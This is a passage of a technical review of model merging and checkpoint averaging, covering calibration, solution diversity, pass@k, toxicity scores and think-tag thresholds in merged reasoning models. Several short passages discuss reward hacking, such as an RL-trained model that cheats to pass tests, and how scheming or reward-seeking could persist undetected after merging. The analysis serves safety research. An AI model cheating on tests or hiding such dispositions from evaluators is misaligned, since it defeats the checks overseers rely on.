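These comparisons cannot isolate the effect of RL, because the released models had gone through several stages of training. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the stages using Tülu 3, a version of Llama-3.1-8B with public checkpoints. They asked each checkpoint 22,267 factual questions and counted wrong answers to which the model assigned an average per-token probability of at least 0.95. These confident errors made up 0.28% of answers from the base model, 1.16% after supervised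 fine-tuning, 2.79% after DPO and 3.83% after RLVR. RLVR therefore accounted for about 29% of the total increase.

The number of confident, correct answers also rose, so counting only the errors overstates the damage. The share of confident answers that were wrong rose from 4% in the base model to 8% and 12% after the first two stages of training, and to 13% after RLVR. By this measure, RLVR did less harm than either earlier stage.

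In other experiments, training with rewards or preferences hurt calibration more than supervised fine-tuning did. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, found that the base Mistral-7B model and a version with only supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated than a version that had also gone through DPO. Similarly, *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports that supervised training gave Qwen3-4B well-calibrated confidence, while DPO and RL on the same data made calibration worse. However, *The Illusion of Certainty* (2026) also found severe overconfidence after on-policy distillation, in which a model learns from a teacher's guidance on its own responses.

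### What merging restored

The table shows the results of spherical interpolation for Gemma-3-12B. ECE and the second column refer to MMLU-Pro.

| λ | Accuracy | ECE | IFEval | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 42.4% | 0.02 | 19.4% | 16.3% |
| 0.2 | 43.9% | 0.13 | 26.6% | 26.6% |
| 0.4 | 44.3% | 0.22 | 40.7% | 38.8% |
| 0.5 | 44.1% | 0.27 | 47.5% | 43.0% |
| 0.8 | 42.1% | 0.40 | 67.1% | 52.9% |
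| 0.9 | 41.4% | 0.43 | 76.2% | 55.1% |
| 1 (instruction-tuned) | 39.8% | 0.53 | 77.1% | 55.8% |

At λ = 0.4, the merged model was more accurate on MMLU-Pro than either parent, and its ECE was less than half that of the instruction-tuned model. Hu and colleagues call such points "sweet spots". But this model followed only 40.7% of the IFEval instructions, compared with 77.1% for the instruction-tuned model, and solved far fewer MATH problems. Someone who needed those skills would do better with λ = 0.9, which kept nearly all of them but removed only about a fifth of the calibration error added by instruction tuning.

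Llama-3.1-8B recovered more of its calibration. On GPQA, the merged model at λ = 0.7 had an accuracy of 33.0% and an ECE of 0.065, compared with 29.1% and 0.320 for the instruction-tuned model and 31.5% and 0.058 for the base model. The improvement in calibration over the instruction-tuned model is much too large to be due to chance, but the 1.5-point advantage in accuracy over the base model may not be. GPQA scores in the study change in steps of about 0.084 points, which implies roughly 1,190 questions and a standard error of at least 1.4 points for each score.

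Hu and colleagues report that merging works better in larger models. In the Gemma family, the best merged model beat the instruction-tuned model on MMLU-Pro by less than one point at 4 billion parameters but by more than four at 12 and 27 billion. About half of that lead, or somewhat less, came from recovering accuracy lost in instruction tuning, since the 12- and 27-billion-parameter merged models beat their base models by only 1.9 and 2.5 points. In the Qwen models, the gains did not rise steadily with size. They were about 1.3 points at 1.5 billion parameters, 5.1 at 3 billion and 2.8 at 7 billion.

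They also suggest λ = 0.5 as a default, because the best value for accuracy seemed to settle around 0.4 to 0.5 in larger models. This holds for the larger Gemma models on MMLU-Pro, but on GPQA the best value was 0.2 for the 12-billion-parameter model and 0.7 for the 27-billion-parameter one, although differences this small could be due to chance. The default also does not fully preserve other abilities. At λ = 0.5, Gemma-3-12B kept about two thirds of its gain from instruction tuning on MATH and half of its gain on IFEval.

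### A sudden change near the instruction-tuned model

Moving from λ = 1 to λ = 0.9 removes only a tenth of the weight difference, but in several models it changed the results abruptly, while the next step changed them little.

| Model and measure | λ = 0.8 | λ = 0.9 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, ECE on GPQA | 0.071 | 0.080 | 0.320 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IFEval | 32.5% | 39.2% | 73.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy on MMLU-Pro | 37.7% | 37.8% | 32.8% |
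| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH | 35.5% | 35.8% | 49.0% |

Behaviour may be very sensitive to small changes in the weights near the instruction-tuned model. A difference in testing could also produce the same pattern. Instruction-tuned models usually receive prompts in a chat template, a fixed layout that separates the user's words from the model's. If the released models received this template and the merged ones did not, the format would explain some of the change.

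One result in the Qwen data suggests that something besides the weights affected the scores. Of the two versions of Qwen2.5-7B made by spherical and ordinary averaging at λ = 0.6, one scored 53.4% on IFEval and the other 32.7%, though their scores on the other four tests differed by less than a point.

Prompt format can have a large effect on confidence. Huang and colleagues tested instruction-tuned models both with their chat templates and with the plain prompts used for the base models. The instruction-tuned Llama-3-8B made 637 confident errors with the template and 108 without it, compared with 18 for its base model. The template therefore accounted for about 85% of the increase over the base model, compared with about 66% for Qwen3-8B and 49% for Mistral-7B. Huang and colleagues conclude that changes to the weights explain most of the overconfidence, but by these counts that is true only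 of Mistral-7B, where the weights account for about 51%. The exact percentages are uncertain because the paper reports 50 confident errors for base Qwen3-8B in one comparison and 92 in another.

Averaging itself still affects calibration. Among the merged versions of Gemma-3-12B, ECE on MMLU-Pro rose steadily from 0.08 at λ = 0.1 to 0.43 at λ = 0.9, and a single change of format could not cause such a gradual rise. The comparison between merged and released models is less reliable and may exaggerate both the recovery of calibration and the loss of skills.

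Going beyond the instruction-tuned model made calibration even worse. When Hu and colleagues extended Gemma-3-12B to λ = 2, its ECE on MMLU-Pro reached 0.67 and its MATH score fell to 0.6%. At λ = 1.1, the model was nearly as capable as the original, but its ECE was already slightly higher on all three tests.

### Diversity and predicting people's answers

Hu and colleagues also tested merged versions of Gemma-3-12B on part of NoveltyBench, a set of open-ended prompts. The benchmark counts the distinct ideas a model produces for the same prompt and scores the answers for utility. The instruction-tuned model tended to repeat itself, while the base model's answers were varied but less useful. Some merged models combined high utility with more variety.

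This is encouraging, but the utility score combines quality with novelty, so a more varied set of answers can raise both measures. The test also covered only one pair of models. Merging with the base model has an advantage for restoring diversity, because it can also reverse losses from supervised fine-tuning.

A second test, SimBench, measures how well models predict the way groups of people will divide their answers to a question, such as a moral dilemma or an economic choice. A good prediction must assign suitable probabilities to the less popular answers too. The best merged model scored 20.4, compared with 18.2 for the instruction-tuned model and 7.7 for the base model. The base model's poor score shows that well-spread probabilities are not enough to do well on this task.

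Temperature scaling is a simpler way to reduce overconfidence. It divides all of a model's scores by the same number, which brings their probabilities closer together. Hu and colleagues object that it needs labelled examples for each task and cannot improve accuracy, because the order of the options stays the same. They also object, less convincingly, that it cannot improve open-ended writing. Sampling at a higher temperature does make answers more varied, though often worse. Outsiders cannot use merging on closed models, however. *EpiCaR* (2026) uses merging as a baseline for a method that trains models to be better calibrated.

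### Toxicity and hazardous knowledge

Merging with a base model may also weaken safety training. Hu and colleagues tested merged models on ToxiGen, a dataset of hateful and harmless statements about minority groups, and reported scores where higher means safer. Gemma-3-12B scored 86.4 as released, 58.2 at λ = 0.9 and 43.3 at λ = 0.5, close to the base model's 43.2. Qwen2.5-7B fell from 82.8 to 58.1 at λ = 0.9. Hu and colleagues interpret the lower scores as an increase in toxic output.

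The *ToxiGen* scores may show that the merged models became worse at recognising hate speech, rather than that they wrote more of it. *Eureka* (2024), an evaluation of large models, describes two ways of using the dataset. In one, the model labels statements as toxic or neutral. In the other, it writes a response, and a second model rates the response's toxicity from 1 to 5. Hu and colleagues used a standard software package whose task page for *ToxiGen* describes only the labelling version. Gemma's scores also stayed between 43.2 and 43.3 from λ = 0 to λ = 0.5, as they would if the model gave nearly every statement the same label.

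On WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, scores changed little. Hu and colleagues conclude that merged models are at least as safe as the base model, which anyone can already download, but some of their merged models scored as slightly less safe. Qwen2.5-7B scored 57.8 on ToxiGen at λ = 0.4, compared with 60.3 for its base model, and Gemma-3-12B got 58.8% of the WMDP questions right at λ = 0.5, compared with 56.2% for its base model. A larger problem is that merged models follow instructions much better than base models do, so a merged model that had lost its safeguards could be more useful to someone with harmful aims.

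### Why calibration could return while other dispositions stay

Calibration has an unusual advantage: pretraining directly encourages it. Nakkiran and colleagues explain this with a model that is 70% confident on a group of questions but right on only 60% of them. With two possible answers, its average loss would be

−0.6 ln 0.7 − 0.4 ln 0.3 ≈ 0.696.

If an overconfident model is right 60% of the time, lowering its confidence to 60% would reduce its loss to about 0.673. A model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no such adjustment can reduce its loss, and pretraining probably finds the adjustments that are easy to learn. In more than 650 evaluations, base models of all sizes were nearly always well calibrated when they answered directly. Merging an instruction-tuned model with its base model therefore moves the weights back toward a well-calibrated model.

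Post-training also seems to preserve much of the information about uncertainty. Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024) studied 14 chat models in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*. Most were overconfident, but the more accurate ones usually gave higher probabilities to right answers than to wrong ones. For GPT-4 Turbo, a randomly chosen right answer had a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one about 86% of the time. A model can be poorly calibrated and still have useful confidence scores. For example, if it is always 90% confident when right and 80% confident when wrong, its scores are inaccurate as probabilities but perfectly distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

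Huang and colleagues found related evidence inside Mistral-7B. A probe on a middle layer could tell confident right answers from confident errors about equally well in the base model and after prolonged DPO. The overconfidence appeared in the final layers, where the gap between the scores of the top two options grew to more than 4 points for wrong answers. With two options and a gap of m, the model's confidence in the leading option is

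1 / (1 + e^(−m)).

A gap of 4 gives 98% confidence and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Suppose merging halved every gap. On questions where the gap was 4 and the model is right 85% of the time, this would remove most of its overconfidence without changing any answers. In practice, merging also changed accuracy, so it does more than shrink every gap by the same factor.

The same calculation is less reassuring for a disposition, such as a tendency to cheat. Suppose an RL-trained model can either cheat to pass a test or admit that it has failed, and it scores cheating 4 points higher. It then cheats 98% of the time. Halving the gap reduces this to 88%, and a model that always takes its highest-scoring option would still cheat every time. The smaller gap would matter more over a long task, where the model would cheat on ten such choices in a row 28% of the time, down from 83%. But a model that pursues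 a goal persistently could return to it after a choice that didn't serve it.

Real merging could do better or worse than this, and Hu and colleagues ran no test that would show which. In their benchmarks, models produce only an answer or a short piece of writing, so the results do not show whether merging affects goal-directed behaviour.

Merging may not restore calibration in models that reason at length before they answer. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models become poorly calibrated on mathematics when they write out their reasoning first. On school mathematics problems, the models' most common answer was almost always right, but many of their attempts gave other answers, so they were underconfident. The base model is therefore a less reliable source of good calibration for a model trained with RLVR to reason step by step.

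## Averaging checkpoints to restore varied solutions in reasoning models

Merging chat models with their base models made some open-ended answers more varied. In a reasoning model, variety raises pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. Dang and colleagues found that supervised training on mathematics removes much of this variety. Averaging a late checkpoint with an early one recovered most of the lost pass@k and also raised accuracy.

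### How supervised training narrows a model's solutions

They fine-tuned two small open models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-2.5-0.5B, for ten passes over 30,000 rephrased problems from GSM8K (school mathematics) and MATH. Pass@1 kept rising during training, but pass@4 and pass@32 peaked early and then fell.

To find out why, they sampled 100 of Gemma's solutions to each GSM8K test problem and compared the final answers, the sequences of arithmetic operations and the overall meaning. By all three measures, the solutions became more alike as training continued. The model was converging on one line of reasoning per problem, so more attempts rarely helped when that line was wrong.

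The same pattern appears in a much simpler model, a linear classifier. Once the classifier separates all its training examples, it can keep lowering its loss just by scaling up its weights, which pushes its probabilities toward 0 and 1. It then becomes nearly certain about new examples too, including those it gets wrong. In a simulation of this case, pass@k fell while pass@1 kept rising.

### Averaging an early and a late checkpoint

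Dang and colleagues averaged the latest checkpoint with one saved after the first pass through the data, usually weighting the two equally (λ = 0.5). The averaged model recovered almost all the lost pass@k and had a higher pass@1 than the latest checkpoint. The averaged model's pass@1 and pass@k also kept improving as training continued. Early stopping preserves pass@k but gives up the later gains in accuracy.

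Pass@k measures how well a model does with a perfect checker, but in practice an answer has to be chosen without one. The researchers tried choosing the most common answer and the one a reward model scored highest. With these methods, the averaged Gemma model did 5 to 7% better than the last checkpoint on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, and its lead grew with the number of samples.

They also trained a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on OpenThoughts-114k, which contains mathematics, science and coding questions with solutions by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. They tested it on AIME24, a set of competition problems. This time pass@k never fell, though it grew more slowly after the third of five epochs. Averaging the checkpoints from the third and fifth epochs again improved both pass@1 and pass@k. This evidence is weaker than the GSM8K results because it comes from only 30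 problems, with only 40 samples for each.

The averaged models were also better starting points for RL. Dang and colleagues used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several answers to a problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Starting from the averaged model, GRPO reached a higher pass@1 with less data than it did from the last supervised checkpoint or an earlier one. A likely reason is that a problem provides no training signal in GRPO when every answer gets the same score. This happens often with a model that solves some problems nearly always and others almost never.

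### Bias and variance in pass@k

Let ρ be the probability that a model solves a given problem in one try. Its average probability of failing k times in a row is E[(1 − ρ)^k], where E is the average over problems. For k of 2 or more, Jensen's inequality gives

E[(1 − ρ)^k] ≥ (E[(1 − ρ)²])^(k/2).

The average of a square is the square of the average plus the variance, so

E[pass@k] ≤ 1 − ((E[1 − ρ])² + Var(ρ))^(k/2).

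Dang and colleagues call the average error rate, E[1 − ρ], the bias. The variance, Var(ρ), measures how much the success rate ρ differs between problems. Raising either lowers the upper bound on pass@k.

Suppose an early checkpoint solves every problem half the time, while a late one always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the rest. Training has reduced the bias from 0.5 to 0.4 but raised the variance from 0 to 0.24. The formula's upper bound on pass@4 falls from 0.94 to 0.84, while actual pass@4 falls from 0.94 to 0.60. The formula, which is exact only for k = 2, correctly shows a drop but understates it.

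Gemma followed this pattern on GSM8K. As supervised training continued, the average error rate fell, but success rates on individual problems moved toward 0 and 1. Averaging reduced both bias and variance.

### Why a higher temperature does less

Raising the sampling temperature also makes solutions more varied. At a temperature of 1.5, Gemma's last supervised checkpoint had lower variance but higher bias. No temperature tested, up to 1.6, raised any supervised checkpoint's pass@k to that of the final averaged model. Min-p sampling, which excludes very unlikely tokens, did not remove the trade-off.

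Overconfidence alone cannot explain why averaging does better. In the linear classifier, scaling down the weights has the same effect as raising the temperature. But in a language model, temperature affects every token, including those where only one choice is correct.

Suppose a problem has two valid approaches, and a model chooses the second 5% of the time. Either approach then takes 100 steps, and the model has a 99.91% chance of getting each one right, so 91% of its solutions are correct. If each choice is between two options, sampling at a temperature of 1.5 raises the second approach's share to 12% but lowers overall accuracy to 39%. As a result, the model reaches a correct answer by the second approach 4.8% of the time, up from 4.6%. Averaging checkpoints could do better if it made the choice of approach more even while keeping the later steps reliable.

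Even so, ordinary sampling leaves much of a model's variety unused. Dang and colleagues calculated how well a model would do if it could submit its most probable distinct answers instead of random samples. With two answers per GSM8K problem, the success rate would rise from about 57% to 76%. (The paper attributes these figures to Gemma in one table and to Qwen in another.)

### Two theorems about RL and variety

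Dang and colleagues' theorems about RL concern a bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among K good options, which pay 1, and one bad option, which pays 0. The first theorem covers GRPO and REINFORCE, a basic RL algorithm, without a KL penalty. If the updates are small enough, then with probability 1

max p_i → 1,

where p_i is the probability of choosing good option i. This happens even if all the good options start out equally likely, because random sampling soon gives one of them a lead.

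The second theorem adds a KL penalty that keeps the learner near its starting policy, p₀. If REINFORCE converges to a policy p*, then for any two good options i and j

p*(i) / p*(j) = p₀(i) / p₀(j).

This follows because the best compromise between reward and penalty multiplies each option's starting probability by e^(r/β), where r is the option's reward and β is the strength of the penalty, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. All the good options have the same reward, so their probabilities grow by the same factor. If two good options start at 30% and 20%, with β = 0.5, they end at about 53% and 35%, in the same ratio as before.

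If language models behave the same way, more RL of this kind will not restore lost variety. The variety would have to come from earlier weights or new data, and further RL without a KL penalty would remove it again. *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning*, an earlier version of the paper, reports that pass@k did not recover when RL followed supervised training.

The theorems treat each option separately, but a language model's solutions share weights, so reinforcing one can make others more or less likely. Real training also stops before it converges. When Yue and colleagues added a weak KL penalty to GRPO, pass@1 stayed about the same but pass@128 fell substantially, so the penalty did not protect variety.

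RL that starts from a narrowed model can also work better than the theorems might suggest. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) describes coding models whose outputs had collapsed under a different kind of RL, based on the models' own probabilities. GRPO brought one collapsed checkpoint to 14.2% accuracy, compared with 14.6% for an earlier checkpoint with much more varied outputs. But GRPO could not restore useful exploration in the most extreme case of collapse.

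### Averaging checkpoints from an RL run

Both checkpoints that Dang and colleagues averaged came from supervised training, so their experiments did not test whether averaging can reverse RL. Zhou and Li (2026) tested this in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* with Countdown, a puzzle that involves combining three or four numbers to reach a target. A program can list every solution to a puzzle, so it is possible to measure the share that a model finds. Pass@k does not measure this share, because a model with one reliable solution to every puzzle would get a perfect score.

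They trained Qwen2.5-3B with PPO. Between steps 50 and 275, pass@1 rose from 5% to 29%, while the share of solutions found in 320 attempts fell from 34% to 11%. Most of the narrowing occurred in the opening (the first number and operation). The late checkpoint reached a valid solution with a chosen opening only 2% of the time on its own, but 21% of the time when given that opening. They also tested 28 openings that the early checkpoint had used and the late one never did in 320 attempts. Given these openings, the late checkpoint completed 53% of its attempts and the early one completed 48%.

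The next step was to average layers 20 to 28 of the two checkpoints equally and keep the late checkpoint's weights everywhere else. The table compares this with other treatments on 100 puzzles, with 64 attempts per puzzle.

| Treatment of the late checkpoint | Pass@1 | Solutions found |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.8% | 11.1% |
| Temperature raised from 0.7 to 1.0 | 26.4% | 12.7% |
| Layers 20–28 averaged with step 50 | 30.5% | 15.2% |
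| Half the attempts made by step 50 | 16.1% | 21.1% |

Averaging increased the share of solutions found by only about four percentage points, a relative gain of 37%, and the rise in pass@1 could be due to chance. Someone with a reliable checker would find more solutions by dividing the attempts between the two checkpoints instead of averaging them. Early stopping might also have worked about as well as averaging. At step 150, the same run had a pass@1 of 32% and found 15% of the solutions, although these figures come from a larger set of puzzles with five times as many attempts at each.

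In another experiment, Zhou and Li trained a related model on several solutions to each puzzle. It found 71% of the solutions, with a pass@1 of 33%. After 500 steps of further training with GRPO, its choices became nearly deterministic, in line with the first theorem.

The 28 unused openings are also relevant to testing whether a disposition is gone. A behaviour can be absent from hundreds of samples and return once the prompt contains its first few tokens, so researchers could test a treated model by writing the start of the unwanted behaviour and seeing whether the model continues it.

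### Does RL add abilities or concentrate existing ones?

What a model loses through averaging depends partly on what RL added. If RL only makes the model choose its good solutions more often, moving back toward an earlier checkpoint makes the model less reliable but removes no underlying ability. Averaging could, however, remove any new abilities that RL creates.

Yue and colleagues argue that current RLVR mostly makes models more reliable on problems they could already solve. During 450 steps of training on competition problems, Qwen2.5-7B's pass@1 on new problems of the same kind rose from 10.2% to 28.3%, while its pass@256 fell from 69.1% to 63.9%. On AIME24, a similar model solved 19 problems after RL, all among the 23 its base model solved. Reduced randomness explained only part of the decline, because the RL-trained model still fell behind when they raised its temperature to make its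 outputs as random as the base model's. By contrast, a model trained on a stronger model's solutions did better than its base model at every number of tries.

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) found that changing a few of a base model's decisions recovered 85 to 100% of RL's gain in pass@1 on four years of competition problems. Pass@16 with these changes was at least as high as the RL-trained model's.

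However, a model may still have learned something new even if its pass@256 falls. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that a model that solves a problem once in eight tries will almost certainly solve it within 256. Further training on that problem cannot noticeably raise its pass@256, but it can make the model's solutions less varied and lower pass@256 on other problems. Between the 5th and 20th passes through the training data, average pass@1 on two hard benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

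They also found that RL let the model solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, although more problems were solved only by the base model. Chance could explain some of the gains, since a model with a 0.2% success rate fails 256 times in a row about 60% of the time. Training only on problems that the model had just failed in all eight attempts gave a stronger result, raising pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

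*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces the losses to problems that the base model rarely solves. If the success rate is 1%, eight samples will all be wrong 92% of the time, so the model may settle on a wrong approach during training before producing a right one.

Another objection is that pass@k counts correct answers reached by luck as well as those reached by sound reasoning. *Steepest Paths First* (2026) reports that, within 192 tries per problem, RL raised the share of 50 hard problems solved with sound reasoning from 16% to 52%. But the original model was tested in a mode that suppressed its reasoning, so much of the gain may reflect abilities it already had.

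*Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025) provides the clearest evidence of a new ability. A vision-language model never solved mazes above a certain difficulty, even with 512 tries, but after RLVR it solved about 10% of mazes with two turns. The effect of RL also depends on earlier training. Bansal and colleagues found that RL applied directly to a pretraining checkpoint raised both pass@1 and pass@32 on GSM8K, whereas RL after supervised training only concentrated the model's existing solutions. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) suggests that RL mainly concentrates abilities on tasks a model can already do, but may add new ones at the edge of its competence.

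Whether RL adds new abilities or only concentrates existing ones matters less on long tasks. Suppose a task has 20 steps and a base model gets each one right half the time. It completes the task about once in a million tries. If RL raises its success rate to 95% per step, it completes the task 36% of the time. If averaging lowered the rate per step halfway back, to 72.5%, the model would complete the task only 0.2% of the time. Averaging can therefore destroy a useful skill even if RL only made the model more reliable at steps it could already do.

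### The choice of earlier checkpoint

To restore varied solutions, averaging must include an earlier checkpoint that still produces them. *Consolidating RLVR Capabilities Across Domains* (2026) found that merging RL-trained models only with one another improved accuracy but did not measurably increase the range of problems solved.

The main limitation of Dang and colleagues' method is that their earlier checkpoint had already been through one pass of supervised training, whereas the original technique, WiSE-FT, used the pretrained model. Averaging in the earlier checkpoint could recover variety lost in later passes, but it could not directly restore any lost in the first.

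This could be a serious problem for models such as Olmo 3 Think, which lost most of its diversity in supervised training. When Karouzos and colleagues made the Think models answer without reasoning first, the answers were no more varied, which suggests that the loss is in the weights.

Averaging with the base model goes further back in training. *AgentCPM-Explore* (2026) does this before RL, merging a base model with its supervised version partly to broaden exploration. But using the base model risks losing more of what training added, and the merged chat models did become worse at following instructions. It also doesn't guarantee that the model will recover everything it lost. *CFA* (2026) describes averages of a vision-language model's weights from before and after RL on a navigation task. Even the best averages remained about 10% worse than the original model on the benchmark where performance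 had dropped most.

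## Blending DeepSeek and Qwen reasoning models with their chat versions

Reasoning models write out long chains of thought before they answer, which makes them accurate but slow. Several research groups have merged them with faster chat models, hoping to shorten the reasoning with little loss of accuracy. Strictly speaking, these merges do not reverse RL, because neither model is an earlier checkpoint of the other. Both come from the same earlier model but were then trained differently. But the researchers tested many mixtures of the same two models, so their results show in detail how behaviour changes with the proportions. In this section, λ is the reasoning model's share of the mixture.

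### DeepSeek-R1 and V3-0324

In *Assembly of Experts* (2025), Klagges, Dahlke and colleagues at the German company TNG merged the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with V3-0324, a chat model from the same family. Both have 671 billion parameters. The researchers scored each merged model on the AIME 2024 competition problems and on MT-Bench, a set of chat questions.

All the merged models worked, and their average score rose gradually with R1's share. Output length, however, rose steeply when that share was around 0.5, as did use of the closing think tag, which R1 writes when it finishes reasoning and V3-0324 never writes. The merged models generally wrote the tag only when R1's share was at least 0.504.

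Klagges and colleagues began every answer with the opening reasoning tag, so they tested whether a model would close a reasoning section already opened for it, which is narrower than testing whether it reasons. The threshold stayed about the same when they merged only some of the weights, although those models wrote much shorter answers.

### The Chimera

R1 and V3-0324 are mixture-of-experts models. In most of their layers, a small network called a router sends each token to 8 of 256 "routed experts", while a shared expert handles every token. Only 37 billion parameters are active for each token.

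To find out which parts of R1 mattered, the researchers mixed R1 and V3-0324 equally, but only in the weight arrays where the two models differed by more than a cut-off. All other weights came from V3-0324. As they raised the cut-off, most of the shared experts dropped out of the mixture first, then the attention layers. Outputs became steadily shorter, but ability held up until the cut-off started to exclude R1's routed experts.

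This led to the model that TNG released, DeepSeek-R1T-Chimera. It takes all its routed experts from R1 and everything else, including the router, from V3-0324. With no further training, it performed about as well as R1 on three benchmarks while using about 40% fewer output tokens.

The Chimera takes its routed experts from R1, and these make up about 97.5% of its weights. This follows from the parameter counts: the model activates 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters when it uses 8 of its 256 routed experts, so the routed experts must hold about 654 billion. Replacing the other 2.5% of R1's weights shortened its outputs by 40%, so the length of a model's reasoning seems to depend partly on different weights than the quality does. A single λ for the whole network could not have separated length from quality in this way.

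The first Chimera may also have used the think tag less reliably than it reasoned. In *Release of DeepSeek-TNG R1T2 Chimera* (2025), TNG called the successor's consistent use of the tag "a major improvement", which suggests that the first Chimera sometimes left it out.

### A sweep from chat to reasoning in Qwen3

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Model Interpolation for Efficient Reasoning*, averaged the weights of the Instruct and Thinking versions of Qwen3-4B at several values of λ. They tested the blended models on AIME 2025, with 64 attempts per problem, and on GPQA-Diamond, a subset of 198 GPQA science questions, with eight attempts per question. "Tagged" in the table is the share of responses that contained the closing think tag.

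| λ | AIME: tagged | AIME: accuracy | AIME: tokens | GPQA: tagged | GPQA: accuracy | GPQA: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Instruct) | 0.0% | 46.6% | 15,097 | 0.0% | 41.3% | 570 |
| 0.2 | 0.0% | 52.2% | 16,794 | 0.0% | 48.9% | 1,107 |
| 0.4 | 1.4% | 55.8% | 12,448 | 4.0% | 61.3% | 5,634 |
| 0.5 | 59.6% | 62.5% | 11,189 | 66.4% | 64.5% | 7,548 |
| 0.6 | 100.0% | 71.0% | 12,681 | 99.7% | 66.2% | 8,769 |
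| 0.8 | 99.9% | 80.5% | 17,574 | 99.9% | 66.2% | 8,427 |
| 1 (Thinking) | 99.9% | 80.4% | 22,813 | 99.9% | 65.8% | 9,114 |

Wu and colleagues divide the sweep into three stages. Below λ = 0.4, the model almost never writes the tag. Between 0.4 and 0.6, the tag goes from rare to appearing in every response, and average accuracy on AIME rises quickly. Above 0.6, AIME responses keep getting longer, but accuracy stops improving after about 0.8. At λ = 0.8, the merged model matches the Thinking model on AIME with 23% fewer tokens.

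The same three stages appeared in a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and in a pair based on Llama-3.1-8B, but the middle stage ran from 0.5 to 0.8 in the Qwen3 model and from 0.4 to 0.8 in the Llama pair.

They also looked for the parts of the network responsible for the tag. Each layer of Qwen3-4B has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. When they set λ to 0.8 but left the feed-forward blocks at their Instruct weights, the share of AIME responses with the tag fell from almost 100% to 0.7%. Leaving the attention blocks at their Instruct weights instead hardly changed how often the tag appeared, but cut accuracy from 80.5% to 71.5%. TNG's result is broadly consistent with this, since routed experts are a kind of feed-forward block.

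The results also depended on which layers were merged. When only the last two thirds were merged, the model produced the tag every time and had an accuracy of 69.5%. Merging only the first third gave a model that never produced the tag and scored 42.5%, below the Instruct model, even though it wrote an average of 32,151 tokens per problem. Long output is therefore no better than the tag as a sign of successful reasoning.

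### Reasoning that the tag does not reveal

On GPQA, much of the change happened before the tag became common. At λ = 0.4, responses were already about ten times as long as the Instruct model's and accuracy had made about four fifths of its total gain, though only 4% of responses contained the tag. The pattern was even clearer in the larger Qwen3 model. At λ = 0.5, it wrote the tag in 1.5% of its GPQA responses and scored 69.8%, slightly above the pure Thinking model's 69.1%. On AIME, it never wrote the tag, but its accuracy rose from 62.0% to 73.6%, about half the total gain.

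The smaller model's AIME responses fit this pattern less closely. They were longer at λ = 0.2 than at λ = 0, but shorter at 0.4. The Instruct model already used about 15,000 tokens on each of these problems, so it was working through them at length without the tag.

Counting think tags can miss reasoning altogether. Wu and colleagues asked the λ = 0.4 model whether it considered itself smart and told it to choose one of three set phrases. The model wrote several sentences weighing the options, in much the same style as the Thinking model, but closed them with the wrong marker, one meant for calling a tool. The count would therefore classify this response as having no explicit reasoning.

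Mistakes like this may also explain an odd result on IFEval, the test of following instructions. Accuracy fell from 83.5% at λ = 0 to 70.2% at 0.4, then recovered to 85.9% at 0.6. Wu and colleagues point out that some instructions limit the answer's length. The scoring program probably also relies on the closing tag to separate reasoning from answer. Without the tag, it would check the reasoning against the instructions too, and a response asked to be one short phrase would fail.

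When averaging removes the marker of a disposition, that is therefore poor evidence that it has removed the disposition itself. If researchers identified scheming or reward-seeking by a characteristic phrase, for example, a merged model might stop using the phrase long before it stopped the behaviour.

### How a steady change in weights produces a sudden change in behaviour

When a model reaches the end of its reasoning, it chooses between writing the closing tag and writing something else. Suppose there are only two options, and that the tag's score minus the other option's score, the logit gap, rises steadily with λ:

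gap = −25 + 50λ.

The probability of writing the tag is then

P = 1 / (1 + e^(25 − 50λ)).

| λ | Gap | Probability of the tag |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −15 | 0.00003% |
| 0.4 | −5 | 0.7% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.6 | 5 | 99.3% |
| 0.8 | 15 | almost 100% |

These numbers are invented, but they resemble what happened in Qwen3-4B. The gap grows by the same amount with every step in λ, but behaviour changes visibly only when the gap is near zero, because otherwise one option is almost certain. This can explain the change at λ = 0.5 without a new mechanism switching on there.

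Some evidence suggests that the change inside these models is gradual. Yang and colleagues found that the internal representations of merged Qwen3-4B models formed a continuous path from the Instruct model to the Thinking model. However, the gap in a real network need not be a straight line, and none of these studies measured it. *Data-Free Layer-Adaptive Merging via Fisher Information for Long-to-Short Reasoning LLMs* (Xia, 2026) shows that the outputs of such merges do not vary linearly with the mixing coefficient.

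Suppose an unwanted behaviour follows the same curve. Averaging an RL-trained model down to λ = 0.4 would reduce the behaviour from near certainty to 0.7%, and a test with a few dozen prompts would probably miss it. But the gap would be only −5, so a prompt that raised it by 5 would bring the behaviour back half the time. Even without such a prompt, an agent that faced the same choice 100 times in a long task would show the behaviour at least once in about 49% of tasks. Researchers who can read the model's probabilities would learn more from the gap than from counting how often the behaviour occurs.

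The threshold varies with the prompt. At λ = 0.55, the larger Qwen3 model wrote the tag in about 35% of its responses on both GPQA and IFEval but in only 1.5% on AIME. At λ = 0.6, the rates were 90% on GPQA, 74% on IFEval and 48% on AIME. If the formula holds, the gap was about 3.6 higher on GPQA than on AIME at λ = 0.55. A test on AIME alone at that λ would have missed a behaviour that was common on the other two benchmarks.

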